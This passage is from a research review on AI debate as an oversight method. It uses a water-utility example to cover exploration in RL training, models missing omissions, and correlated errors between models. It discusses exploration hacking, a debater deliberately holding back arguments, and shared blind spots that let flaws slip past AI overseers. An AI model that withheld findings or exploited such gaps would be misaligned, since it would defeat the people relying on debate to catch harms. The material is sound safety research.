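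The probabilities of all Bob's possible critiques add up to one, so when training makes a winning critique more likely, others must become less likely. These may include good critiques that he didn't produce. The more critiques he produces, the fewer good ones remain outside the group he produces. Liu and colleagues simulated this with 128,000 possible choices, 10,000 of them correct. Some correct choices lost probability during training when there were few samples, but none did when there were very many. But 512 attempts are still far too few for the rarest arguments, such as the corrosion argument, which would appear in only about one group in 200.

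### Training on questions the model has never solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, which counts against the strongest reading of Yue and colleagues' results. But a larger number of problems that the base model could solve became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

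Chen and colleagues explain this by pointing to how little room for improvement is left once a model has solved a problem at all. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 is

$$1-(7/8)^{256},$$

which is almost exactly one. Further practice on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't noticeably raise its pass@256, and it still makes the model's solutions less varied. In one run, going from 5 passes through the training problems to 20 raised average pass@1 on two harder collections only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Stopping earlier would have kept most of the gain and avoided much of the loss.

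When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult problem sets. The model would have learned nothing from those problems under GRPO, which subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and so leaves zero when every attempt fails. Their method instead gives each failed attempt a reward of −1. This makes those attempts less likely and all others more likely, but it doesn't indicate which of the others to try.

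A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on a 30-problem competition from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7. The ten-point gain is only three problems, and on three larger collections the method did little better than the base model at 256 attempts. The trade-off was a pass@1 score about one to two and a half points below that of the best alternative.

Other changes to the training algorithm have had similar effects. In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 88.4 per cent of problems within 128 attempts, compared with 91.4 for the base model and 92.9 for one trained with a version designed to explore more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a different objective solved three competition problems that neither its base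 model nor a GRPO-trained model had solved. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from the particular training method rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Chen and colleagues' approach would be harder to use in a debate. In mathematics, an answer certainly exists even when all eight attempts fail, but eight critiques of plan A may fail because nothing is wrong with it. Discouraging all eight would then push Bob towards stranger and stranger complaints about a sound plan, and a weak judge would eventually accept one.

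Cai and colleagues supplemented reinforcement learning with worked solutions from a stronger teacher model. They had the model attempt each problem 256 times to find those at or just beyond its limit. The teacher wrote solutions to about twenty of these problems, the model was trained on them, and reinforcement learning continued on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points.

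Writing twenty examples takes little work, but the writer has to know enough to produce them. A teacher that knew about the corrosion could write examples that helped Bob find the argument, although a utility with such a teacher could just ask it about the plans. A developer might do better to write examples about delayed harms from the past, such as lead pipes, and hope that Bob learned to look for similar harms, though the experiments in mathematics don't show whether he would.

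### Debaters that can look things up

Bob might search more widely if he could consult the utility's records instead of relying on memory. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding who directed a film and then where the director came from. Given 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. Both models solved 84 mathematics problems without a search tool, a task that was not part of the training.

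The difference is small, but it is larger for other agents. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to find and use information, and the trained model did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. Models seem to have more to learn from reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, because a model that can do each step separately may still rarely complete the whole sequence.

Zhai and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from how the model used the texts it had retrieved, and less from what it searched for. Better searching would be more useful for finding an unsuspected harm. If Bob happened to open the file on pipe materials, training might help him see why the additive was dangerous, but it might do less to make him open the file in the first place.

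In this experiment, a copy of the model trained to imitate expert answers to the same training questions solved 73 of the 100 two-step questions, four fewer than the base model. So the success of Cai and colleagues' worked examples may depend on choosing problems near the limit of what the model can solve and following the examples with more reinforcement learning.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that trained agents kept their lead as the number of attempts grew. But the lead shrank when the agents could take only a few steps, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. To see why, the researchers put a trained model and its base model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose a better action than the base model in only 46.8 per cent of situations in programming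 and 42.8 per cent in a simple navigation game. After the researchers planted a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3 and 65.7 per cent.

The training had taught the agents to recover from errors more than to choose a good first step. Unlike a programming agent, which gets feedback when its code fails a test, Bob gets no feedback when he overlooks the pipes. A debate of a few short statements would also give him little time to recover.

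### Rewarding variety

A critic's training resembles automated red-teaming, in which one model learns to find inputs that make another misbehave. An attacker rewarded only for success has no reason to look for a second kind of weakness once it can reliably exploit the first. Similarly, if complaints about the smell always persuaded the board, Bob would have no reason to look for other harms.

One remedy is to reward novelty as well. Zhai and colleagues trained one version of their search agent with a bonus of 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct answer, whenever it retrieved a combination of texts that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. In a debate, Bob could earn a similar bonus for raising a subject that his other critiques had left out. This would encourage him to raise the pipes, but also irrelevant subjects such as the colour of the water tower. If the scoring measured novelty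 by wording, he could collect the bonus by rephrasing a complaint about price.

Another option is to train a debater to make each argument with a frequency proportional to the reward it earns, as a class of methods called GFlowNets aims to do. Suppose that Bob wins 60 per cent of debates when he raises the smell but only 5 per cent when he raises the corrosion, because the board usually doesn't believe him. If he were trained only to maximise wins, he would eventually stop raising the corrosion. If these were his only two arguments, proportional sampling would have him raise the corrosion in one debate out of thirteen. He would lose most of those debates, so a developer would give up some persuasiveness for a wider range of arguments.

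*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of research problems from UK AISI, suggests testing GFlowNets and related methods to achieve unexploitable search, the randomised choice between equally good plans described earlier. It leaves open whether they would work.

### How to tell whether a debater has searched enough

A debater that never tries the corrosion argument will also stop improving at some point, so a plateau doesn't show that it has searched enough. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees "a major gap" in their safety case. They list six early ideas for closing it, and strongly expect that new methods of examining a model's internal workings will be necessary. Three of the six ideas are ways to measure how well a debater has explored without using such methods, and UK AISI also lists these three as open research questions.

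The first is to train a separate model to predict how much more reward a debater would gain by exploring further. If it predicted large gains, the developer would know that training had stopped too soon. Its predictions would presumably depend on the results of earlier debaters' exploration. It could learn that longer training usually produces better arguments about price, but if no debater had ever won by raising slow chemical damage, it would have little basis for predicting a gain from exploring that kind of harm.

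The second is to sample a trusted model many times and keep its best result. Suppose that Bob wins half his debates, while the best of 1,000 critiques from a weaker but trusted model would win 80 per cent of the time. Bob is then missing arguments that the weaker model can find, either because he was poorly trained or because he is holding back. The trusted model's win rate is a lower bound on how well he should do. If the trusted model finds nothing better, the developer learns much less. If it mentions the corrosion once in every 100,000 critiques, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including it, and the developer would need about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A trusted model that has no knowledge of the additive wouldn't produce the argument in any practical number of samples.

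The third is the test described earlier, in which the developer freezes Alice and trains Bob further. A sharp fall in Alice's reward would show that the earlier training had not reached equilibrium. A steady reward is weaker evidence that it had, because Bob still explores with the same model and much the same method, so he may miss the corrosion for the same reasons as before.

In its list, UK AISI also asks whether penalties or bonuses that keep a model's behaviour varied could prevent poor exploration without slowing training too much. It leaves open whether exploration hacking, in which a model explores poorly on purpose, happens in practice.

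Developers can test these measurements by withholding an argument from a debater's training and seeing which measurements detect the gap. Success would show that a measurement can find the kind of gap that researchers thought to create. UK AISI suggests a related test, in which researchers deliberately train models to explore badly and then try countermeasures on them.

All three measurements detect missed reward, so they are only as reliable as the judge. Buhl and colleagues warn that more exploration does not necessarily improve outcomes if the reward is a poor guide. If the board wouldn't believe a warning about the pipes, or if both plans used the additive, Bob would lose no reward by leaving out the corrosion, so he could pass all three tests without mentioning it.

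## Whether models notice what has been left out

A debater may have an incentive to attack plan A and plenty of room to think, and still read the plan without noticing that it omits the pipes. Researchers have tested whether models notice omissions by removing part of a text and asking a model what is missing.

### Deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the easiest version of the task. A model receives a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and has to list the deleted lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers and pull requests (proposed changes to a computer program). A short conventional program could find every deleted line by comparing the two versions line by line.

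The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. A perfect score is 100. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on pull requests. Fu and colleagues then inserted foreign lines into poems and pull requests instead of deleting lines. Three models scored about 99.5 at finding the insertions in poems and at least 86.2 in pull requests. The same three scored between 30 and 74 at finding deletions in poems and between 29 and 36 in pull requests. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a debater could miss a single gap in a long plan.

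Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on what they have read. Each piece of text gets a "key", and the model compares what it is looking for with all the keys and uses the pieces that match. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no key to match. To test this explanation, they put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. The scores of three models rose by 41.9 per cent on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal how many gaps there are and where.

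Much more recent models have similar trouble with pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images edited to remove an essential part of something, and asked directly whether that part was visible. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised that the part was missing in 46.9 per cent of the images and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54.2 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent for human annotators. The models were almost always right about the unedited images. When they were wrong about the edited images, they more often called the missing part clearly visible than hard to see. They may be reporting what such a picture normally contains.

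### Clinical notes with one fact removed

A critic of a plan has no complete version to compare it with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a task closer to the critic's. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note. A second model, the reviewer, reads the transcript and the draft and flags mistakes. In three published audits of AI-drafted notes, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of errors.

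To measure whether reviewers catch omissions, the researchers needed notes with exactly one known fault. Notes written by doctors were no use as a standard, because all 98 that they audited differed in some important way from the transcript. They therefore built 500 pairs of notes as follows:

1. A model listed the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three other models checked the list.
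2. The researchers used the list to repair the existing note, which gave them a clean version.
3. They made a copy with one fault. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one.
4. For the removals, a panel of models from different developers checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult. The panel rejected 44 per cent of the attempts, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note. The researchers deliberately kept some pairs of this kind and labelled them by how much of the fact was left.

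Counting how many faulty notes a reviewer flags would be misleading, since a reviewer that flagged every note would catch every omission. Fox and colleagues instead had the reviewer score both notes in a pair and measured

$$D=\frac{\text{pairs where the faulty note scored lower}+\tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Paired discrimination, or *D*, is the share of pairs in which a reviewer gives the note with a fact deleted a lower score than the original, with ties counted as half. A reviewer that can't tell the two notes apart gets 0.5, however strict or lenient it is. One reviewer, asked to score notes for both accuracy and completeness, gave the note with the omission a lower score in 27 per cent of pairs and the same score in 63 per cent, so its *D* was 0.585.

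The researchers tried eight designs, varying whether the reviewer looked only for unsupported statements or also for omissions, whether it gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether they asked it once or eight times. *D* ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed a similar gap with a Gemini model as the reviewer. The notes with added or altered content were made in an earlier round than most of those with omissions, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

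Sebastian Fox, the lead author, is affiliated with Composo, a company that uses a reviewer of this kind in its own evaluations and so has an interest in finding one that works. The paper openly reports that that reviewer scored 0.52 on omissions.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues didn't test people, but they cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, but they caught about the same share of the plain factual errors. The task and texts differed from those in Fox and colleagues' study, so the comparison is only suggestive.

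### Why rewording and voting did not help

Telling the reviewer to look for omissions mainly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. When it gave a single yes-or-no verdict, adding completeness to its instructions raised the share it flagged from 9.6 to 40.3 per cent for notes with omissions and from 8.9 to 31.8 per cent for clean notes. Asking it eight times and combining the answers improved *D* by only about 0.04. Voting removes random errors, but it adds little information if the reviewer can't tell two notes apart.

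The researchers also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples and rewrites it using an account of what went wrong. Its best rewrite for an ordinary reviewer raised the score by 0.004 on notes reserved for the final test, far less than the variation between runs.

A reviewer can check an altered statement against the transcript, but when it is asked whether anything is missing, it has nothing in particular to look up, and none of these changes gave it anything.

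The winning prompt from an earlier GEPA search told the reviewer to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It scored 0.55 on omissions because the researchers had allowed no reasoning and only a short answer, which left too little space for the list. With room to reason, the same prompt scored 0.67. A debate developer could make the same mistake by limiting the debaters' reasoning so tightly that a good search method never wins and training discards it.

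### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues also built the idea into a pipeline. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another drops weak or duplicate facts, leaving about 38, and grades those by severity. The reviewer then answers a narrow question about each fact, such as whether the note records the patient's allergy to clindamycin. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

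| Method | *D* on added or altered content | *D* on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary reviewer | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline that lists and checks | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list alone accounted for only about a third of the improvement. When an ordinary reviewer had the list but still gave one overall score, *D* on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the notes kept back for testing. Separate verdicts on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts would have lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Clean notes contained 95.3 per cent of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 per cent. A debate judge who gives each side a single overall score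 could miss a serious omission for the same reason.

The remedy has drawbacks. The pipeline is poor at spotting false additions, because they don't remove anything from the list. It also caught none of the 57 cases in which a fact was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere. Real notes leave out many things, most of them harmlessly. On 261 notes from real scribes, the share of apparently sound notes that the pipeline flagged rose to 22.4 per cent. The single prompt flagged 44.2 per cent until the researchers reset its threshold.

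The test may also be circular, because the researchers used lists of facts both to build it and to pass it. They answer that a separately written recipe with different prompts did about as well as the pipeline. In ten cases where the pipeline and the best ordinary reviewer disagreed, a physician agreed with the pipeline every time without knowing which judgment came from which, though the physician was also a co-author of the paper.

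### Reviewers can check only what they can name

The same weakness appears outside medicine. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models to review answer keys, which were lists of words that can express a given meaning. The researchers had added two wrong words to some keys and removed two right ones from others. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71 to 86 per cent of the wrong words but restored only 10 to 15 per cent of the missing ones. A model with 72 billion parameters restored 37.5 per cent, but it proposed more than five unwarranted additions per complete key. Some of these additions may have been real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked.

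A cleaner test removed that doubt by giving the reviewer, GPT-5.1, 15 words, a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. GPT-5.1 restored 64 per cent of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to 54 per cent of the complete lists. The difference between those figures could be due to chance. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found a related trade-off in news previews, where reasoning models caught more misleading omissions but also wrongly flagged more of the honest previews.

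Reasoning can solve the problem almost completely when the model has a list to work through. When GPT-5.1 was asked to pick out every word that fitted a rule, it scored 0.67 out of 1 without reasoning and 0.98 with it, because it could test each word in turn. Chen and colleagues also had models write tests for computer programs, a task in which the models must think of the cases themselves. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a good deal on this task but did not help GPT-5.1.

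They give a general argument for why omissions are hard to rule out. Suppose Bob has an infallible oracle that tells him whether plan A will cause any harm he names. He asks about smell, taste, leaking joints and shortages in a drought, and each time the answer is no. He would get the same answers whether or not the additive corrodes iron. To tell the two cases apart, he has to ask about corrosion, and the hard part is thinking of that question. Unless he can ask about every possible harm, or somebody tells him how many there are, he can't certify that the list is complete. He may still happen to think of corrosion, so the argument doesn't show that omissions always go unnoticed.

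This matters for debates that improve a plan over several rounds. If critics mostly catch false statements and Alice corrects them, each round makes the plan more accurate but leaves the same omissions. Chen and colleagues report that in a working system with 43,227 scored items and an adversarial review stage, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions in the answer keys by ten to one. That ratio depends on models' own verdicts, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

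### Flaws that a model recognises but does not mention

A model may be able to detect a flaw and still leave it out of its critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would have missed. The researchers also compared how well the models could tell good answers from flawed ones with how well they could state the flaws. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into a critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that trained critics caught more errors in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported errors that weren't there, though less often when a person worked with them.

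Later work has shown that results depend heavily on how researchers present the task. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier words. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5 per cent lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 errors in a user's message would correct about 28 of the same errors in its own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models had the knowledge to correct the error but were not using it.

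This favours debate, because Bob reads Alice's argument as somebody else's even when they are the same model. But when Tsui presented models' naturally occurring mistakes as another person's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. Changing the apparent speaker helps a model catch errors that it can easily recognise, but its own natural errors are often harder to recognise. This is one reason to ask how often two different models miss the same thing.

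A narrow task can also lead a model to leave out findings it would otherwise report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. One leading model was largely unaffected. In another test with 24 cases, a separate critic with an open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding.

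"Argue that plan B is better" is a narrow assignment too. If an appendix to plan A lists both the additive and the iron pipes, a model might identify the danger when asked what could go wrong but never raise it while arguing about price. Asking each debater an open question before the debate would be an easy precaution. Such a question worked for Shin because the case already described every emergency, but the debaters' documents may not include the fact that would reveal the corrosion.

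### A checklist for the water utility

A transcript records what a clinical note should contain, but no record lists the effects plan A will have over the next twenty years, so somebody has to think of them.

Suppose the utility's staff draw up a checklist from their last five projects: price, taste, smell, bacteria, supply in a drought and disruption to roads. Bob checks plan A against each item, as the pipeline checks a clinical note. He will probably notice if the plan doesn't deal with drought. But if it deals with all six items, it passes, even though nobody has mentioned the pipes. Having Bob compete with Alice adds little here, because Alice can use the same checklist when she writes the plan.

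Adding "pipe life" would help, but the wording matters. Alice's two-year trial would be enough if the plan only had to cover pipe life, but not if it had to include evidence that the pipes will last ten years. Only someone who had already thought about slow damage would be likely to write the stricter requirement.

A model reviewer can't be relied on to fill the gaps in a list it is given. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models reviewed whether answers relied on clauses that were no longer in force, using a registry that linked old versions to new ones. The researchers then deleted half the links. The reviewers could still read both versions of each clause, so they might have worked out the missing links. One of them, a Gemma model, caught 25 faults that a simple lookup in the damaged registry missed, but missed 24 that the lookup caught.

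The utility could do better by writing a rule that generates the questions. For each pairing of a chemical in the plan with a material the water touches, Bob would have to say what happens after twenty years. Six chemicals and eight materials give 48 questions, including one about the additive and iron, even if nobody suspected a problem there. The rule fails if the inventory is wrong, for example because only the retired engineer remembers that some of the pipes are iron. It also covers only reactions between chemicals and materials, so it would never produce a question about whether the additive's only supplier might close. A long list produces false alarms too: if Bob wrongly reports a problem on 2 per cent of the questions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98<sup>48</sup>, or about 62 per cent.

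A compulsory question has one advantage over rivalry, because the debaters have to answer it whether or not doing so helps them win. When both plans use the additive, Bob has no reason to raise the corrosion himself, but he can't avoid a question about iron pipes. If he answers honestly that nobody has tested the additive for longer than two years, the board can pay a laboratory to run a longer test. Alice and Bob could still both give a comforting answer, since neither gains by contradicting the other. The board would therefore do better to ask a separate critic of each plan.

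## How often two models miss the same thing

A separate critic of plan A has a strong incentive to raise the corrosion, but can do so only if it notices it. If the critic overlooks whatever Alice overlooked, its reading adds nothing. The value of a second debater therefore depends on how many harms each debater misses and how often they miss the same ones.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Write *p*<sub>1</sub> for the share of harms that Alice misses, *p*<sub>2</sub> for the share that Bob misses, and *ρ* for the correlation between their errors. The share that both miss is

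$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest comes from the debaters' tendency to fail on the same harms. If each debater misses 30 per cent of harms, the product is 0.09 and the square root is 0.21, which gives:

| Assumed correlation | Harms that both miss | Share of Alice's misses that Bob catches |
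|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

These correlations are assumptions that show how the formula behaves, not measurements of debaters.

Bob's own ability matters too. At a correlation of 0.3, training him to miss only 20 per cent of harms would cut the share that both models miss from 15.3 to 11.5 per cent. If the developer instead replaced him with a very different but weaker model, which had a correlation of only 0.1 with Alice but missed 45 per cent of harms, both would miss 15.8 per cent, slightly more than before.

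### Mistakes about the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged fixed claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They got many of the verdicts from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true.

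With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9 per cent, compared with 9.8). With another kind of probe, the correlation was also lower for different families (0.35, compared with 0.42), but the share that both accepted was slightly higher (8.9 per cent, compared with 8.4).

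The difference in correlation mattered so little because about half of the joint error was the overlap expected by chance, which depends only on the two models' accuracy. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only the three families that had more than one model, using the first kind of probe, the part due to correlation fell from 4.9 to 3.8 per cent, while the part due to chance rose from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent. Joint error ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs and sets of claims, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

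Larger surveys have found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models from different companies.

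*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance between two accurate models. Model judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Such a judge may do little to correct a blind spot that the debaters share.

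The 60 per cent figure from Kim and colleagues measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not a value for *ρ*. If Alice writes about price and Bob writes about smell, their answers differ, but both have missed the corrosion.

### Forecasts of future events

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied a task closer to predicting a delayed harm. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77.

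Newer models have since replaced these. The models also made their forecasts after the events had happened, so they may have read about some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1 per cent of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were very confident and right. Without those questions the correlation was 0.78, so obvious leaks do not explain the result.

A more serious problem is that Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so they tend to be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half the events happen and two forecasters each toss their own coin to decide whether to say 30 or 70 per cent, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show on its own that the models reason alike, and it would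 be a mistake to put it into the formula for joint misses.

Spiro also compared the models' biases with those of people who made forecasts before ChatGPT was released. Across five subject areas, the people tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models. Five areas are too few to establish much, but the result is plausible because models learn from what people write. If nobody has written about the additive's effect on iron, the board may be no more likely to think of it than Alice or Bob.

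### Newer models

More recent models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers, using pairs for which the preferred answer was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

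Among six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for how difficult the pairs were for a group of weaker models hardly changed the overall average, so the strong models seem to share some mistakes that those weaker models don't make.

Two models can have highly correlated errors and still rarely be wrong together. The six leading models were wrong 11 per cent of the time on average, with a mean correlation of 0.44, so the formula implies that two of them would both be wrong about 5.5 per cent of the time. Five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20 but were wrong 34 per cent of the time, so two of them would both be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. In either group, a second model would be right in only about half of the cases the first got wrong.

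Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 when they paired a leading model with a smaller one. By the formula, both would be wrong in about 4.8 per cent of cases, slightly less often than two leading models would be. But in about 29 per cent of cases, the smaller model would be wrong and the leading model right. If the smaller model served as Bob, the board would have to deal with many bad objections for a small gain.

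### One model in both roles

In self-play, Alice and Bob have the same knowledge, but different instructions and random variation can still lead them to notice different harms.

Suppose a model misses 30 harms in every hundred. If it misses the same 30 on every attempt, Alice and Bob will both miss them and *ρ* is 1. If each attempt instead has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing each harm, *ρ* is 0 and Bob will catch 70 per cent of what Alice missed. The correlation between two attempts by one model therefore depends on how much of its failure is random and how much recurs on every attempt.

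*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an error correlation on hard questions of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Suppose the same figures applied to harms, and each debater missed 30 per cent of them. If Bob were a different but equally able model, instead of the same model as Alice, the share of harms that both miss would fall from 25.8 to 17.8 per cent. That is a useful improvement, but Bob would still miss nearly three in five of the harms that Alice missed.

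Debaters in self-play might differ more than repeated answers do, because one defends a proposal while the other attacks it. Training the debaters separately could also make them differ more. Two of Hossain and colleagues' judges were trained from the same Qwen model and differed only in the random seed, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. These were small, inaccurate judges on another task, so this range is only loosely comparable with 0.80.

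Using different models as debaters also loses the even match of self-play. If Bob is much weaker than Alice, he may notice the corrosion but be unable to defend his warning. A developer would want a rival about as strong as Alice, but the strongest models are the ones that tend to make similar mistakes.

### Adding more debaters

If two debaters have a blind spot in common, a developer could add more. For a vote among *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, researchers often estimate how many independent judges would be equally informative:

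$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

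These figures are too pessimistic for finding harms, because they apply to majority votes, and only one debater has to think of a harm to raise it. The relevant number is how often every debater misses the harm. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, all 67 failed the same 17 problems.

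Chen proves that two groups of three or more models can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair, yet differ in how often all the models are wrong at once. So a developer who wants to know what a group misses has to test the whole group.

Choosing varied models can help. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, replacing some of the six most accurate models with models ranked between 15th and 32nd made the panel more accurate, because the strongest models largely duplicated each other. A developer could choose critics in a similar way, provided the judge could handle more false objections.

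### Thinking of a harm without a prompt

The utility could ask a model whether the additive corrodes iron, what the additive does to iron, or what is wrong with plan A. Most of the measurements above resemble the first question, because the models had a claim to assess or a list of answers to choose from. In a debate, Bob has to think of the pipes himself. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that they used fixed claims, and that errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written.

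Chen tested models on 79 difficult science questions, with and without answer options. When options were given, at least one model got each question right, but without options all the models missed the same ten questions (12.7 per cent). Part of the difference is luck, since at least one model in a large group will almost always guess right among a few options. Bob can't rely on that luck, because nobody gives him a short list of harms that includes the right one.

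Even without options, the question told the models what to think about. None of these studies measured how often two models asked for a plan's faults would both fail to think of the same one. The rate could be lower than for fixed claims, because random variation might lead the models to different subjects, or higher, if their training has given them the same habits about what to mention. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' answers on creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's answers did. This is only a hint that the rate could be higher, because looking for harms is a different task.

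Agreement between the models doesn't help an overseer notice the omission either. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, by asking about pairs of opposite claims. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, both have made a mistake. This method wouldn't catch two models that never mention the pipes, because they haven't contradicted themselves.

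### Planting known harms

Researchers could measure joint misses directly by planting harms. They might take 100 sound plans, put one known harm in each, and ask Alice and Bob separately to list the faults. If each debater misses 30 of the harms, including 20 that both miss, the formula gives a correlation of (0.20 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.52. This would be a correlation for noticing harms, which none of the studies above provides.

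Software testers can plant faults to estimate how many real ones they have missed. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the idea to Mills in 1972. Suppose testers find 16 of 20 planted faults and 40 real ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found 80 per cent of the real faults, so there are 50 in total and they have missed ten.

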